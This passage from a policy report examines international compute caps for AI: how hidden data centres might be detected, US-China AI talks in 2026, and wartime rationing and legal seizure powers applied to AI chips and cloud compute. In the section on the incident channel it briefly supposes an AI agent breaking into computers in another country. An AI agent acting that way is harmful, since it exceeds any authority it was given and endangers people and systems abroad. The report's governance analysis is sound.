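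| Design | Threshold | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry in Sastry and colleagues | None set; the registry could cover only certain chips or quantities | Auditors of the ledger | Liability for diversion |
| MIRI treaty, Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP for training; 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Treaty inspectors, with American and Chinese intelligence agencies | Diplomatic pressure, then economic sanctions, then disruption of the project |
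| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | No FLOP limit | National officials and intelligence agencies | Penalties for companies; sabotage of a rival state's project |
| Pause Button, Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP for training, as a first limit | Auditors of the supply chain and of usage logs | Fines and seizure of chips |
| Aguirre's agency | 10^27 FLOP for training; 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster | International agency | Countries outside the agreement lose access to advanced chips |

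The training limits in the table differ by a factor of 1,000, and other proposals set even lower ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one with a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 reaches in about a month. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s almost ten months. Some of these plans would allow larger runs in a single international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues propose audits instead of a fixed ban. National AI safety institutes would audit developers above a threshold and could pause a project whose risks they found unacceptable.

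In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten consider which part of such a system would fail first. They divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden chips. After comparing eight proposals, they conclude that most of the work in them went into monitoring known chips. Only the MIRI treaty would gather chips into monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two jobs would remain manageable even if an agreement had to cover much smaller clusters, but that hidden chips would soon become impossible to find.

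### Finding a secret data centre

A count of large holders would naturally start with production records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are, and Epoch has identified data centres that hold only about 15% of them, although it looked only for large ones.

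Tracking purchases of other equipment may help fill the gap. A data centre needs transformers, cooling machinery and network equipment as well as chips, and Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests watching who buys them. If a company with no declared data centre orders cooling for ten megawatts of servers, an inspector has a reason to visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, adds that suppliers could disclose their records privately to keep them from competitors.

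Satellites mostly detect the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs large chillers or cooling towers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Infrared images may also show the heat.

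With 1,000 chips, the same site could use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel. With 100, it would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, but the result fits what is known about the cooling equipment.

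Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres but cannot confirm that a site is one. Data centres use power steadily day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and US officials have found 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A site with its own power station may not appear in a utility's records, so inspectors would also have to look for unexplained generators and fuel deliveries.

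People may be the best source of information about a secret data centre, since any of the workers who build it, install the chips and keep them running could talk. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources (spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and official interviews) as highly feasible within a year. But a smaller site needs fewer workers, and a government that threatens informants with prison may keep them quiet for a long time.

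Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators who combined these methods could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them. If a government was trying to hide a site, investigators could not rule out a secret one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the figure for unhidden sites rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

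### What 1% of the chips could train

If a registry covered 10 million H100s and could not account for 1%, 100,000 chips would be missing. In a year, at 40% of peak speed, they could do

100,000 × 3.96 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10^27 operations

That is more than 12 times the threshold in Biden's 2023 order and about 1,250 times the limit in the MIRI treaty. It is enough to train about 300 models like DeepSeek-R1. Even so, a 1% error would be far smaller than the 15% gap between Epoch's and Nvidia's counts of Blackwell chips.

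The missing chips could train one large model only if they were together, or at least well connected. Scattered in lots of 16 across 6,250 places, they would be of little use for that. In one building they would need about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Auditors should therefore worry less about many small errors than about a single owner or region where the numbers repeatedly fail to add up.

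Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a secret site could be, but not how long it could stay secret. The table shows how long it would need to stay secret for various limits on training.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |

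If inspectors have a 5% chance each month of discovering a given site, the site has a 54% chance of going undetected for a year, and a 95% chance of going undetected for the 29 days that 10,000 chips need to reach 10^25 FLOP. A lower training limit is therefore harder to enforce, because inspectors have less time to find a site that breaks it. The 10^27 FLOP limit is much easier to enforce, but it would allow models far larger than those MIRI wants to ban.

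### Sovereignty, secrets and central power

The MIRI treaty would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, which could later admit other members. Scher and colleagues defend this because a small council can act quickly and the two countries already lead in AI. Brazil or India might reasonably ask why they should admit inspectors and give up large training runs under rules that two other governments can change. Scher and colleagues propose offering such countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then imposing economic sanctions if those incentives fail. Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty out of their analysis but acknowledge that sovereignty concerns may defeat an agreement before any technical problem does.

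Companies and armed forces would also worry about their secrets. A ledger showing how many chips each country has, and where, would be very valuable to spies. Sastry and colleagues add that an official who had seen the reports might later take a job with a competitor. They compare cryptographic proofs of compute use to methods that let nuclear inspectors confirm a warhead is real without learning its design. Until such proofs are ready, the MIRI treaty would need inspectors with continuous physical access to the machines, which is much more intrusive than a list of serial numbers.

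But secrecy has dangers too. During the Cold War, American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and the supposed "missile gap" created pressure to build more American ones. Sastry and colleagues argue that unexplained purchases of AI chips could have a similar effect. A shared count could reassure both sides if it showed they were fairly evenly matched, or if the weaker side did not respond by buying more.

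Central control of compute could be abused. A government with a complete list of chip owners could shut down a newspaper's AI system or favour its friends. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could help authoritarian governments, but argue that superintelligence would be worse, because between one and ten people might control it. This argument will persuade only those who expect superintelligence soon. Sastry and colleagues offer a more modest answer: leave small users out, require several parties to agree before anyone restricts a training run, and give those affected legal protections. The 16-chip limit is hard to reconcile with leaving small users out.

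### Home-made chips and better algorithms

A registry that starts at TSMC would miss chips made elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that a factory for advanced AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and that the few existing factories are easy to watch. Known factories that foreigners may not enter are harder to monitor. Huawei already makes AI chips in China, so the registry would need inspectors in Chinese factories or reliable instruments on their machines. Inspectors could also compare a factory's purchases of materials with the number of chips it declared. These checks would require China's consent, just as counting American chips would require the US government's.

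Better algorithms are probably the strongest objection. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, quoted by Sastry and colleagues, argued that inspectors could count nuclear weapons because they were physical objects, whereas the main advances in AI take place in people's minds. Inspectors can count chips, but the number that matters keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance drops to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in

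log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The secret site would then have shrunk from one that satellites can usually find to one that looks like a hotel. Faster chips would shorten the time further. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

Aguirre would keep lowering the limit, which works only while inspectors can find the smaller sites. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more efficient AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for officials to interview and monitor. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. A ban would also be much harder to verify than a count of chips, because researchers can work on algorithms at home. But without restricting research in some way, a cap on compute could only delay the models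 it was meant to prevent.

### What governments have agreed

No government has adopted any of these designs. The closest thing to negotiations is a dialogue between the United States and China, which both governments announced in September 2026 after a summit in Washington. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China's State Council calls them the AI Dialogue.

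Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example of such an incident would be an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the chip approvals for China, said the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allowed.

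Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US government announced its limits on rented compute. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover ways to test advanced models and avoid misunderstandings, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

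None of these terms involves counting or capping chips. The MIRI plan would begin with confidence-building and information-sharing measures, and the incident channel could be a small first step of that kind. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new American limits, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

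## Rationing and seizure in war, and how they differ from cloud markets

During the Second World War, the United States rationed metal to its own industry because factories wanted more steel, copper and aluminium than the country produced. Officials at first marked the most urgent orders so that suppliers would fill them before others. The marks soon stopped showing which orders were most urgent, and the government began allocating the metal directly.

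### When every order is urgent

*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how priority ratings for military orders became inflated. Officials graded orders A, B or C, with ten steps in each grade, and a factory had to finish an A-1 order before an A-2. An official who gave an order a low rating might be blamed if it arrived late, so officials tended to rate everything A-1. Contractors could pass their rating on to their suppliers, and they overused high ratings too. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten new ratings, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Later it added higher ones, up to AAA.

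Even the atomic bomb project had to keep up with what its official history (Manhattan District, 1947) calls the "gradual inflation of priorities" throughout the war. The history has a whole volume on priorities.

The underlying problem was that the armed services had ordered too much. In the first half of 1942 they signed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the American economy had produced in its best previous year. Time magazine reported an official estimate that essential uses of steel alone came to 117% of the country's maximum capacity. A steel mill can use ratings to decide which orders to fill first, but when the top-rated orders add up to more than it can make, it can't use the ratings to decide which of them to leave out.

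### The Controlled Materials Plan

The War Production Board, which ran the war economy, announced a replacement in November 1942. The Controlled Materials Plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium. *Full Tide of War*, part of the US Bureau of the Budget's history of wartime government, describes the change from priorities to allocation as one from a queue to rationing. It worked like this:

1. Each main contractor listed the metal that it and its suppliers needed, and when they needed it.
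2. A "claimant agency", such as the Army or the Office of Civilian Supply, added up its contractors' lists and sent the total to the Board.
3. The Board compared all the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
4. The agency divided its allotment among its contractors, who divided theirs among their suppliers.
5. Each share carried an allotment number, which gave the holder the right to buy that much metal from a mill.

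The plan began with seven claimant agencies, according to the Office of War Information's *Victory* (1942), and had fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). The Board's industry branches gave allotments to makers of common goods sold to everyone, such as electrical parts. Anyone who cheated risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Suppose that mills can make 100 tons of steel and three agencies ask for 125 (all invented figures).

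| Agency | Tons requested | Tons allotted |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 60 | 50 |
| Navy | 45 | 36 |
| Civilian supply | 20 | 14 |
| Total | 125 | 100 |

Under the old system the Army and Navy could both have rated all their orders A-1. Those orders came to 105 tons, so some A-1 buyers, probably the slowest, would have gone without. Under the plan the Army has 50 tons and must decide what to give up. It might give 30 to a tank maker and 20 to a shell maker. If the tank maker passes 8 tons to the company that builds its gearboxes, it keeps 22. Contractors had to divide their allotments in this way, whereas they could copy a rating onto as many orders as they liked.

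The Board also had to allot the metals in the right proportions. If a vehicle takes 10 tons of steel and 1 ton of copper, an allotment of 500 tons of steel and 40 tons of copper is enough for only 40 vehicles and leaves 100 tons of steel unused.

The real figures for carbon steel in the last quarter of 1943 were much like those in the example. The agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons, and the Board expected a supply of 15.4 million. It deliberately allotted more than that supply, 16.7 million tons or about 85% of the request, apparently to keep the mills under pressure.

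The plan did not cover finished parts such as valves and motors, which were often scarcer than the metal. A manufacturer with too many top-rated orders had to fill them by date. The Navy might therefore get electrical equipment for a ship it would not launch for another year, while the Army waited for parts it needed at once. In February 1943 the Board began to approve and freeze delivery schedules for the worst cases. A government that rationed AI chips but not memory or electricity would risk a similar imbalance.

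### Did rationing win the war?

Many historians have credited the plan with the huge rise in American arms production in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late to have caused the rise. It became compulsory in July 1943, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Their statistical tests found no general acceleration afterwards.

They also found that agencies and contractors did not use all their allotments. In the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel they had received. People rarely leave ration tickets unused when a good is scarce, so the shortage had probably eased by then. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to a gold rush. The government offered high profits and paid for new factories, and companies hurried to build them.

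They accept that the plan may have saved some metal or labour. Productivity in the shipyards of the Maritime Commission, which built the wartime merchant fleet, rose by about 12% between July 1943 and its next peak, but long production runs probably explain most of this. The timing argument is convincing about total output, but it is less useful for explaining who got the metal, which is what rationing decides.

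The Controlled Materials Plan was also less centralised than its reputation suggests, because the Board made a few large decisions and left the rest to people who knew the contracts. An earlier scheme had required the Board to approve materials individually for each of some 10,000 large contractors, which was more than its staff could handle. A government that had to ration compute could likewise give each ministry a quota of chip-hours without having to judge every training run.

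### Buying to keep supplies from an enemy

Rationing works only where a government can give orders. In neutral countries the Allies had to outbid Germany, and they sometimes bought goods mainly to keep Germany from getting them, which economists call preclusive buying.

The best-known case is wolfram, the ore of tungsten, which Germany needed to harden steel. Caruana and Rockoff (2003), in *A Wolfram in Sheep's Clothing*, conclude that American buying in Spain succeeded, because Germany paid more for tungsten and used less of it. But the buying was expensive, as Spanish tungsten prices rose by 3,000%, according to a May 1945 press report, *Commodity War in Neutral Countries*. Higher prices also encourage more mining, and the enemy may get some of the extra ore.

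Portugal was a harder case because its leader, António Salazar, had promised ore to Germany. In a telegram (1943), the State Department told the American minister in Lisbon to find out exactly how much, so that Washington would know what "leavings" it could buy. By 1944 the United States wanted Portugal to stop the sales altogether, and was ready to buy more Portuguese cork and textiles to make up for lost mining jobs. If Salazar insisted on supplying Germany with some ore, Washington would accept a cap of 250 tons a quarter for each side, according to a later State Department telegram.

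According to the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*, an oil embargo would have put more pressure on Salazar, but the Allies also wanted air and naval bases in the Azores. Portugal stopped its wolfram exports to Germany only in June 1944. That March, a British MP had claimed that Spain and Portugal supplied 90% of Germany's wolfram, but the minister did not confirm the figure and said that a short answer would be misleading (Hansard, 1944).

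Uranium suited this method better because few mines produced it. In September 1942 the US Army bought about 1,200 tons of rich ore from the Belgian company Union Minière, which had shipped it from the Congo to a warehouse in New York. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium for both countries so they did not bid against each other. That September, Belgium agreed to give the two countries first claim on the Congo's ore.

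General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, estimated in December 1945 that the Trust controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. But the Soviet Union was willing to pay almost anything for uranium, so it developed poorer deposits at home and in eastern Europe, and it tested a bomb in 1949.

### Five ways for a state to take what it needs

People often use "seizure" for several different acts, each with its own law. A state can order a company to serve it first, take property and pay for it, take temporary control of a company, confiscate an enemy's property, or capture property in territory that its army occupies.

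In the United States, priority orders rest on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts for materials and services and put them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Since the law covers services, it could probably reach rented compute. The supplier charges its normal price and keeps its property. It can refuse an order on limited grounds, such as not selling the item requested. Orders now carry one of two ratings, DO or the higher DX, which the Pentagon reserves for a small number of programmes.

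The Act protects a supplier from liability for damages caused by obeying a priority order. If a cloud company delayed a start-up's training run to fill such an order from the Air Force, the start-up would be unlikely to win damages from the company.

The same title bans hoarding. Once the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more than they reasonably need or stockpile it for resale above the market price. President Trump used this power for masks and other medical supplies in 2020. The ban would be hard to apply to AI chips, because a company with 10,000 chips in storage could say it needed them for a data center that was behind schedule.

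The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A separate law on military service still allows the president to take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, in return for fair payment. That law refers to "articles or materials", so a cloud company could argue that it does not cover computing.

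Whatever statute the government uses to take private property, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires it to pay just compensation. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a temporary taking in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949). The Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for most of the war, and the company, which had no other plant, had to abandon its customers. The Court held that the company could claim for the lost value of its customer routes as well as a fair rent for the building and machines. A cloud company whose customers left during a requisition would have a similar argument.

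When the government requisitions a supplier's output, the supplier's customers might get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer had a contract for cheap steel plate when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output. The Supreme Court decided that the government had taken the steel, not the contract, and owed the buyer nothing. An AI developer that rents its chips could easily be in the same position, unless its agreement amounts to a lease of the building or machines.

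Under **temporary control**, the state makes a company's decisions while the owners keep their shares. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to run most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to close them. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* because Congress had not given him that power. A president who wanted to run a company's data centres would need a law that allowed it. Other countries have such laws. In 2022, Germany put the local business of the Russian oil company Rosneft under a government trustee, initially for six months, and then repeatedly renewed the arrangement.

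**Confiscation of enemy property.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president freeze foreign property during a national emergency that arises largely abroad. Unlike confiscation, freezing does not transfer ownership to the government. If the president froze a Chinese company's servers in Virginia, the company would still own them but could not use or sell them.

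Since 2001 the Act has also allowed confiscation if the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and the owner took part on the other side. President Bush used this power in March 2003 to take about $1.7 billion of Iraqi state money. In a declared war, the older Trading with the Enemy Act gives wider powers.

Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an army occupying foreign territory may keep the enemy state's movable property if it is useful in war. The army must respect private property, with two main exceptions. It may requisition goods and services for the needs of the occupying force, in proportion to what the area can supply, and must pay or give a receipt. It may also seize privately owned weapons, means of transport and equipment for sending news, but must return them and settle compensation when peace comes.

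The drafters were thinking of telegraphs, so their description of equipment for sending news fits a router fairly well but is a poor fit for a rack of AI chips that only trains models. Taking a ministry's own AI servers would be much easier to justify than taking Amazon's.

### The state of the Defense Production Act

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, so the American priority power is less dependable than it looks. Those provisions lapsed from October to November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not sign new contracts with priority ratings during the gap, but work under existing ones continued. Congress then extended the Act to January 2026 and again to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).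 A House bill would add another five years.

Trump invoked the Act on 22 October to finance oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026). His administration evidently thought at least the financing powers were still in force three weeks after the expiry date.

Recent presidents have mostly used the Act to pay or persuade companies. In June 2026, with munitions running short in the war with Iran, Trump relied on a section that allows voluntary agreements among manufacturers, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. Some in Congress want tighter limits on compulsion. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) that month would limit a president's control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with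 a possible 180-day extension. Under that limit, wartime rationing of AI chips could last only about as long as it takes to build one large data centre.

### A cloud contract beside the five acts

In the table, the first four rows after the cloud contract are based on American law, and the last row is based on the Hague Regulations. Details differ in other countries.

| Act | Consent | Price | Duration | Who may refuse | Remedy | What the user or state obtains |
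|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract | Both sides agree | Market price | The agreed term | Either side, before signing | Credits or damages under the contract | Working compute, with power, staff and support |
| Priority order | Not needed from the supplier | The supplier's normal price | Until the supplier fills the order | The supplier, on limited grounds | Ask the agency to change the order | An earlier place in the queue |
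| Requisition | Not needed from the owner | Just compensation, usually market value | Permanent or for a set period | Nobody, if a law authorises it | Sue for more money, or challenge the authority | The property, or the use of it |
| Temporary control | Not needed from the owner | Depends on the law and the owner's losses | Until the state or a court ends it | Nobody, if a law authorises it | Challenge the order in court | Power over the company's decisions |
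| Confiscation | Not needed from the owner | None | Permanent | Nobody | Prove that the owner is not an enemy | Ownership |
| Capture | Not needed from the owner | None for state property; payment or return for private property | Permanent for state movables; until peace for seized private equipment | Inhabitants, if a demand breaks the rules, at great risk | Claims after the war | Whatever the army finds and can keep |

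A priority order is the wartime measure closest to a cloud contract. The supplier still gets paid, its staff still run the machines, and the customer whose work is delayed loses the most. It resembles ordinary commercial rationing, except that the state decides whose order comes first.

A developer that reserves a data centre for five years under a take-or-pay contract may keep more compute from its rivals than a priority order lasting a month. But the provider agreed to the contract, and the rivals can look elsewhere, which they could not do if a government put its own orders first with every provider.

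### What seized servers are worth

In 1945 Soviet search teams in Germany found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, reportedly said the uranium saved about a year. Unlike uranium oxide, which is just as useful after it is moved, a server is much less useful once it leaves its data centre.

Power and cooling are the first difficulty. Ten thousand H100s in their servers can draw nearly 13 megawatts before cooling. A building with that much spare power capacity is hard to find even in peacetime, and an invading army may have destroyed the local grid as it advanced. Newer chips come in racks that weigh well over a tonne and need liquid cooling.

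The chips also need their network and the software that runs them as one machine. A captor could probably get ordinary Nvidia servers working again, since many engineers know them and much of the software is public. Google's TPUs would be far harder to get working, because few people outside Google have ever operated the systems they depend on. The captor would also struggle to find spare parts and people willing to work for it.

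If customers hold the encryption keys, whoever seizes the servers cannot read the data or models stored on them. The captor can still erase the disks and use the chips for its own work, but a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train may be worth more than the servers.

Moving the machines also takes time. Suppose a government needs 10,000 chips for 180 days. It could compel the operator to provide them where they are, which gives 1.8 million chip-days. Or it could seize them and move them to a site of its own. If the move takes 120 days and ruins a tenth of the chips (invented but not extreme figures), it gets

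9,000 × 60 = 540,000 chip-days

which is only 30% as much. It would also pay more. At $2 per chip-hour, compelled service for 180 days costs about $86 million. Compensation for the machines at $35,000 per chip, including the server, would be about $350 million. Seizure makes sense mainly when the government wants the chips for years, does not intend to pay, or cannot trust the operator.

Compelled service has limits. The Defense Production Act does not cover contracts of employment, so engineers can resign. A reluctant company can also do only the minimum required. The state can compel only companies within its jurisdiction. Malaysia could order a data centre in Johor to serve its army first, but it could not order Nvidia to send replacement parts.

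A manufacturer may be able to disable its machines after they are seized. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it as far as Chechnya. CNN reported that somebody then locked the machines remotely. Nvidia says its chips have no remote kill switch, so seized H100s could not be locked this way.

### Nexperia

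The Dutch government's action against the chipmaker Nexperia is a recent case of temporary control. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in very large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had applied before. His order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Europe's supply of its chips, including decisions to move equipment or technology abroad. The order could last up to a year, and normal production could continue.

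The Netherlands did not seize or nationalise Nexperia, though news reports often said it had. Wingtech kept its ownership, and the state did not take the chips or pay for anything. In a separate case requested by Nexperia's own managers, the Amsterdam court of appeal went further, suspending the Chinese chief executive and putting almost all the shares under independent management. The state's action and the court's are easy to confuse because they happened within days of each other.

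The order did not secure the supply of chips. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of its products to a plant in Dongguan, China, for packaging. On 4 October the Chinese government stopped exports from that plant. Within weeks carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after China had begun to allow shipments again. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

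Karremans controlled the head office, but the finished product depended on a plant in a country where he had no authority. A government that took control of an AI chip designer would face the same problem if TSMC made the designer's chips in Taiwan. Taking control of a cloud company at home would give a state more power over the product, since the chips, staff and power supply are all in the same place.

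### Data centres in the Gulf war

Data centres became targets in March 2026. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran at the end of February, and Iran responded with strikes around the Gulf. Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere.

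This was destruction, which is not one of the five acts, and no state obtained any compute. The laws on requisition and occupation do not apply. The relevant question is whether each building was a military objective, meaning that it contributed effectively to military action and that attacking it offered a definite military advantage. That question is difficult to answer for a data centre that serves both banks and an army.

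The strikes showed an advantage of renting. A bank with copies of its data in another region could move there within hours or days, while a company that owned damaged servers would have had to replace them during a shortage. But a large training run is harder to move than a website, because few regions have thousands of idle AI chips. Cloud contracts also usually excuse the provider for failures caused by acts of war, so a customer would probably bear its own losses.

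### Has any state requisitioned AI compute?

No government is publicly known to have requisitioned AI compute. American agents have seized smuggled chips, but as evidence or as the proceeds of alleged crimes. The public pools in India, South Korea and Europe consist of compute that governments bought, subsidised or built.

Russia may have come closest to seizing computing capacity in wartime in March 2022, when Western cloud companies were leaving and it was running short of data storage. The newspaper Kommersant reported that officials were considering taking over servers that foreign companies had left behind. The idea concerned ordinary storage and servers rather than AI chips, and there is no public evidence that the government carried it out on any scale.

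The nearest US case concerned a model. In February 2026, according to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He did not use the Act, and the government instead moved to exclude Anthropic from defence work. It therefore remains untested whether the Act can force a company to provide a service it does not sell to anyone.

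A secret order is possible, and a government on good terms with its cloud companies might never need a formal one. So far states have found it easier to pay. A government that can rent a working cluster for six months for $86 million has little reason to fight the cluster's owner in court, unless every other buyer is offering more or no compute is left to rent.
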